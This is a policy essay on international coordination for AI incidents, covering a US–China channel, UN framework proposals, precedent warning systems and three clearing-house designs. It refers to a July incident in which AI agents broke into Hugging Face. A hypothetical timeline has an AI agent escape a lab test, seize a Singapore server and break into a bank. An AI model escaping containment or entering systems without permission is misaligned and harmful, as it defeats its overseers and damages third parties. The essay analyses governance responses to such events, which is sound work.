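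Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The most specific result was an agreement that AI should not take major military actions on its own, which Bessent described to CNBC, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. The leaders may return to the subject in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

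Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, because it can't pass on incidents it doesn't know about. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold, and each would probably need technical staff dedicated to the work.

The threshold for a call will be harder to settle than it sounds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If American AI agents entered a Chinese company's servers and copied some files but broke nothing, Washington would call Beijing that day under Triolo's threshold but might never call under Chan's. If it didn't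 call and Chinese engineers found the intruder themselves, they could easily mistake it for an American intelligence operation. Preventing that misunderstanding is one of the main reasons to have a channel, so the lower threshold seems better, even though it would mean more calls.

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, suspects that the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and China objected, which supports his view. Reporting an AI system's failure also reveals something to a rival about how the system works, so both governments will be tempted to keep quiet about the incidents that matter most.

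Even a perfect channel would cover two countries. Australia would have learned nothing from it about its health portal.

### The case for slow forums

It is tempting to conclude that a yearly forum has no business with frontier AI at all. I think the record supports something weaker.

Principles can last much longer than models. Governments adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and still use them. The first draft of the EU AI Act, from 2021, aged less well because it sorted AI by use and had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The principles lasted better because they mostly describe what people owe each other, while the draft described a technology. For example, a duty to tell a country when your system has broken into its computers would make as much sense in 2030 as it does now.

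Trust also builds slowly, but officials can then rely on it when they need to act quickly. The US–China channel came out of the second of three meetings between the leaders in 2026, and officials on either side will answer a call more readily from someone they have met. The same may be true of delegates who met in Geneva, though it is hard to get to know a duty officer at a two-day meeting of thousands of people.

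Capacity is the strongest of the three arguments. Every fast channel needs a competent person at the receiving end, and a country needs years to train and retain such people. Their skills become outdated, but a good incident responder who learned the job on human hackers is still far more useful against an AI agent than no responder at all.

One objection is that none of this helps during an emergency. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told nobody abroad, and Swedish engineers found out two days later when their radiation alarms went off. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before, but they made no difference.

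But the guidelines helped afterwards. The accident made governments willing to sign a binding convention on early notification, and they had adopted one by 26 September, five months later. They could move that quickly partly because experts had already worked out what a report should contain. The OECD's common form for AI incidents is AI's closest equivalent to those guidelines. Most developing countries had no part in writing it, and the consultations before the Compact review are their first chance to change it while there is no crisis.

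## Designs for faster coordination

At the Bridgetown summit, António Guterres asked governments to work faster than the Compact review requires. He wanted them to develop "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The deadline would be November 2027, weeks after the earliest likely date for the review.

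### What Guterres proposed

allAfrica lists six parts of the framework:

- safety measures that all countries have in common
- similar methods of testing AI systems
- clearly stated standards and safeguards
- a minimum level of transparency
- checks on advanced models by independent evaluators and overseers
- help for every country to carry out the rest

Xinhua reported that Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other. In his opening speech, he asked countries to use comparable evaluations and common terms, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

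Three days before the summit, his technology envoy, Gill, had lowered expectations. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said, according to Global Issues. Countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems. The nearest existing model is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST in the United States. NIST, which had only one government to satisfy, needed about 18 months from its first request for comments to publication in January 2023.

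The joint call from Bridgetown was also weaker than Guterres's own appeal, because it urged governments only to "begin discussions" on a framework, which they could do by attending one meeting. No UN body has a mandate to draft the text, so the obvious place to start is the consultations that Williams and Cha will hold before the review.

### What the proposal leaves open

According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council the day after the summit that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. Regulators in those industries can ground aircraft, reject drugs or close reactors. A non-regulatory framework gives nobody such powers, so its value depends on three details that Guterres did not supply.

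National institutes could evaluate the models and have the most experience of testing together, but most countries do not have one. Developers could hire their own evaluators, who would depend on the developers for future work. A UN team would be more widely acceptable, but developers would be reluctant to show it unreleased models.

The leaders who signed the Norway–Finland call in September wanted qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access", according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. That could mean permission to prompt a finished model, or the employee-like access that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested. Only employee-like access would let an evaluator read the logs of an agent that had misbehaved in an internal test.

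The same leaders suggested an international institution that would bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they did not specify the thresholds or set up compulsory tests, and that neither Britain nor France was on the September list of signatories.

Camelli and de Mooij's roadmap in NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) offers a partial answer. It includes "disclosure thresholds", presumably the points at which a developer must tell others what a test found. Governments could agree on these more easily than on a rule for stopping a release. If a model crossed a threshold, the developer would inform the regulators in every country where it sells, and each regulator would act under its own country's law.

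In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for a stronger body, an international organisation that would set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. This measure is more specific than anything Guterres proposed, and it would probably have prevented the July break-in, because the agents needed a connection to reach Hugging Face.

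Yoshua Bengio signed the letter while co-chairing the UN's scientific panel, which is not supposed to prescribe policy. He is free to sign letters as an individual, but a government that dislikes the panel's findings may not separate his personal views from the panel's work. Days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. That may be true for models on the European market, but the main model in the July incident was never on that market.

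### Four existing warning systems

Governments and engineers have built fast warning systems in other fields without creating a world regulator. The table draws on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the International Health Regulations, the charter of the Financial Stability Board, and the published rules of FIRST, a network of computer incident-response teams.

| System | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Staff |
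|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention, 1986 | A radioactive release that could cross a border and affect another state's safety | The states at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency | "Forthwith" | A contact in each member state and one at the agency, on call at all times |
| Health regulations, 2005 | Usually an event that meets two of four tests, such as being unusual and likely to spread abroad | The World Health Organization (WHO) | 24 hours after the government has assessed the event | A national office in almost every country, and WHO duty officers |
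| Financial Stability Board, 2009 | No single event; members regularly look for weaknesses in the financial system | Central banks, finance ministries and regulators, then the G20 | None for a warning | A few dozen people in Basel |
| FIRST, 1990 | A member team's own judgement | Whichever teams the sender chooses | None | A small central staff; hundreds of member teams do the work |

**The nuclear convention** depends on the responsible state reporting its own release. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported a release. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in a 2019 study that it had probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, but Russia denied this. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if the release was its own.

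Even so, the stations showed that something had happened, and the wind helped scientists work out where. AI has no equivalent, because a victim's records may not show which model broke in, and the server involved may be in a third country.

The health regulations work better when a government stays silent. WHO can act on unofficial sources such as news reports, ask the government to confirm them, and expect at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses WHO's help and the danger is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

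WHO's system for reporting outbreaks did not work well at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. According to WHO's timeline, its staff found a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China for information the next day. Chinese officials provided it on 3 January. WHO could not punish a slow answer. Governments can also delay notification, because the 24-hour limit starts only once they have assessed the event.

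For AI, no international body has the right to ask a government or a developer such a question, and most countries have no designated office to answer it.

The Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal obligations, but its members have real power at home. A central bank governor who hears a worrying report at a meeting can act on it the same day. Members have also agreed to let their peers review how they apply the Board's standards.

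Financial authorities can still ignore the Financial Stability Board's standards in a crisis. When Credit Suisse was collapsing in March 2023, Switzerland arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, backed by public guarantees, instead of using the plan it had prepared under those standards for winding up the bank. AI officials have a harder problem because most of them have no legal power over a frontier developer.

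FIRST has the most useful method for sharing confidential information. The sender marks each message with a colour that shows who may see it, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). This lets teams warn each other about a weakness in a product before its maker has fixed it.

Politics has damaged the network, though. FIRST, which is legally based in the United States, suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules, and suspended Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022. An AI network could lose Chinese members in the same way. It would also have far fewer competent teams to call on in poor countries. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but an AI network would often have no fix to send out because nobody yet knows how to repair a model's tendency to break rules.

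### Three designs

The precedents suggest three ways to make a broad AI forum faster. The cost figures are rough estimates that assume $200,000 a year per staff member.

| | Secretariat that issues alerts | Small group that reports to a universal forum | Institutes with a neutral clearing house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours, once somebody gives it the facts | Hours or days for members; possibly months for others | Hours for a warning, weeks for test results |
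| Inclusion | Every country gets the same alert | Poor | Good, if every country names a contact |
| Secrecy | Weak, since it serves 193 governments | Strong | Strong, since institutes keep the full reports |
| Cost per year | About $8 million for 40 people, before any testing | Little, since members use their own officials | About $3 million, plus the institutes' own budgets |
| Great-power consent | Not needed to create it, but needed for information | Essential | Needed for some steps, but not for basic warnings |

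**A standing secretariat** would be the easiest design for most countries to understand. When Guterres launched the Dialogue in September 2025, he promised that the Panel would be the world's "early warning system and evidence engine", according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. The Panel's forty part-time scientists can provide evidence but can hardly serve as an early warning system. A secretariat with duty officers and permission to publish could warn every government within hours.

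A majority in the General Assembly could create it over American objections. But the secretariat would have to ask American developers for information, and they could refuse. If the secretariat wrongly blamed a company's model for an attack on a hospital, the company's customers might leave before anyone corrected the mistake. After one such error, the staff would probably start checking alerts with the governments concerned, and lose much of their speed.

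**A small group** could act with less publicity and more legal force. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida in December. Britain can at least convene developers. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other large companies attended the launch of AI principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, although these are not meant to shape regulation.

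The United States and China may not join a coalition of the willing. The Financial Stability Board is useful because both belong to it. Some scientists in both countries support similar cooperation on AI, though neither government has to follow their advice. In Venice in 2024, a group that included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of China proposed "Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions" to coordinate on AI risk, according to EIN Presswire's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024).

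Even if both powers joined, the countries left out of this design would repeat their old complaint. A report to the Dialogue six months after a decision would let them comment on the decision but not influence it. The Board partly solves this problem through regional groups that bring in about 70 other jurisdictions, and an AI group could do the same. The design suits decisions that need legal power, such as whether to restrict a dangerous model in several large markets at once.

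**A network of institutes with a clearing house** needs the least new authority. The institutes would keep the detailed reports and do the testing. A small neutral office would hold a list of contacts in every country, pass on short notices, and put questions to developers. It would have no power to assign fault or give orders.

The existing network would need to take on a new task, keeping staff on duty around the clock. Governments agreed in Seoul in 2024 that their institutes should seek "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical work, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Researchers do that work, mostly during office hours. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five staff, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. Keeping two on duty would require ten staff, at about $2 million a year, plus perhaps $1 million for secure systems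 and translation.

The clearing house should probably be part of the UN. A UN office has legal immunities and would be less exposed to one country's export rules than FIRST is. China and India could also name contacts there without joining a network that Western governments founded.

This design is the best of the three for warnings because it can start with whoever agrees and still reach everyone else. It is much less useful for deciding whether a developer should release a model.

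### A hypothetical incident

Suppose the clearing house exists, every government has named a contact, and the main developers have promised to answer its questions within 24 hours. Early one Saturday, an AI agent escapes from a test at a Californian company. It takes over a server in Singapore and uses it to break into a bank in Barbados through a previously unknown flaw in the bank's software. Forty banks in other countries use the same software.

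| Time | What happens | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The agent enters the bank's systems and copies staff passwords | Nobody has noticed yet |
| Hour 7 | An engineer sees strange logins, and the bank tells the Barbadian contact | The bank, to protect its reputation |
| Hour 9 | The contact sends the clearing house the times, the network addresses and the method of entry, but cannot name a model | The Barbadian government, if it fears a run on the bank |
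| Hour 10 | The duty officer asks developers to search their logs, and asks Singapore about the server | A government could tell its developers not to answer |
| Hour 12 | Contacts in countries that use the software get a restricted warning | The software's maker, if it will not identify its customers |
| Hour 15 | The hosting company in Singapore disconnects the server | The hosting company, if it insists on a court order |
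| Hour 22 | The Californian company finds a match and stops the agent | The company, on its lawyers' advice |
| Hour 26 | Every country's contact gets a short notice with the type of system, the type of harm and the institute handling the case | The United States, if it persuades the office to wait |
| Day 4 | The software's maker publishes a fix | The maker, if it is slow or disputes the flaw |
| Week 2 | American and British institutes begin testing the model | The company or the US government, by refusing access |
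| Week 5 | The institutes send Barbados a summary of the cause | The US government, by classifying the findings |
| Week 10 | The clearing house publishes the dates on which each party knew and told others | Any party that withholds its dates |

The warning to the other 40 banks at hour 12 is the most valuable step. They can look for the same strange logins and block the same point of entry without knowing which company built the agent, or even that it was an AI. Delaying the warning until the developer was identified would leave them exposed for at least ten more hours in this example. After the real break-in at Hugging Face, the wait was nine days.

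The question to developers at hour 10 also improves on current practice, since a victim currently has to guess whom to call. Under this design, Barbados could ask every participating developer at once without accusing any of them. An honest company with no match could answer in minutes, because searching logs for a network address is routine.

A company that finds a match has good reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure could lead to lawsuits or lower its share price. The clearing house could discourage this by telling all governments which developers had not replied by the deadline. A false "no" would be harder to catch, though the later tests might expose it. Governments of large markets could do more by making truthful answers a condition of selling AI there. A company that lied about a case from Barbados could then lose customers in Europe.

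The American government is the most serious obstacle. It could ask the company to say nothing while intelligence officials studied the break-in, and keep foreign testers away from the model. If the bank had been Chinese, Washington might also have preferred to use its own channel with Beijing. Barbados would still get the server disconnected and the software fixed, because neither depends on American consent, but it might never learn why the agent attacked a bank.

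### Where the design would fail

The incident would go much worse if the attacker were running an open-weight model on a private server. Every developer could truthfully report no match, and the company that built the model could not switch it off. The warning to other banks would still work, but most of the other steps in the timetable would not.

Another danger is too many queries. Human criminals commit most break-ins, and victims often cannot tell a person from an agent. If each of 193 contacts sent only one query a week, developers would get about 28 a day. They could automate the search, but the duty officers would still have to read every case. The clearing house should therefore accept queries only from national contacts, and only with some sign of an AI agent, such as hundreds of simultaneous sessions. This rule would miss some real cases.

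No one would compensate the bank either, but its lawyers could use the published dates to help show that the company knew about earlier escapes and did nothing.

Governments could set up the contact list in the first half of 2027 without waiting for Guterres's framework, and leave the questions about evaluators and thresholds for the consultations. The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs exercises to check that its members' contacts respond. The clearing house could test its own list by calling every number at 3 a.m. local time and publishing the names of the countries where someone answered.
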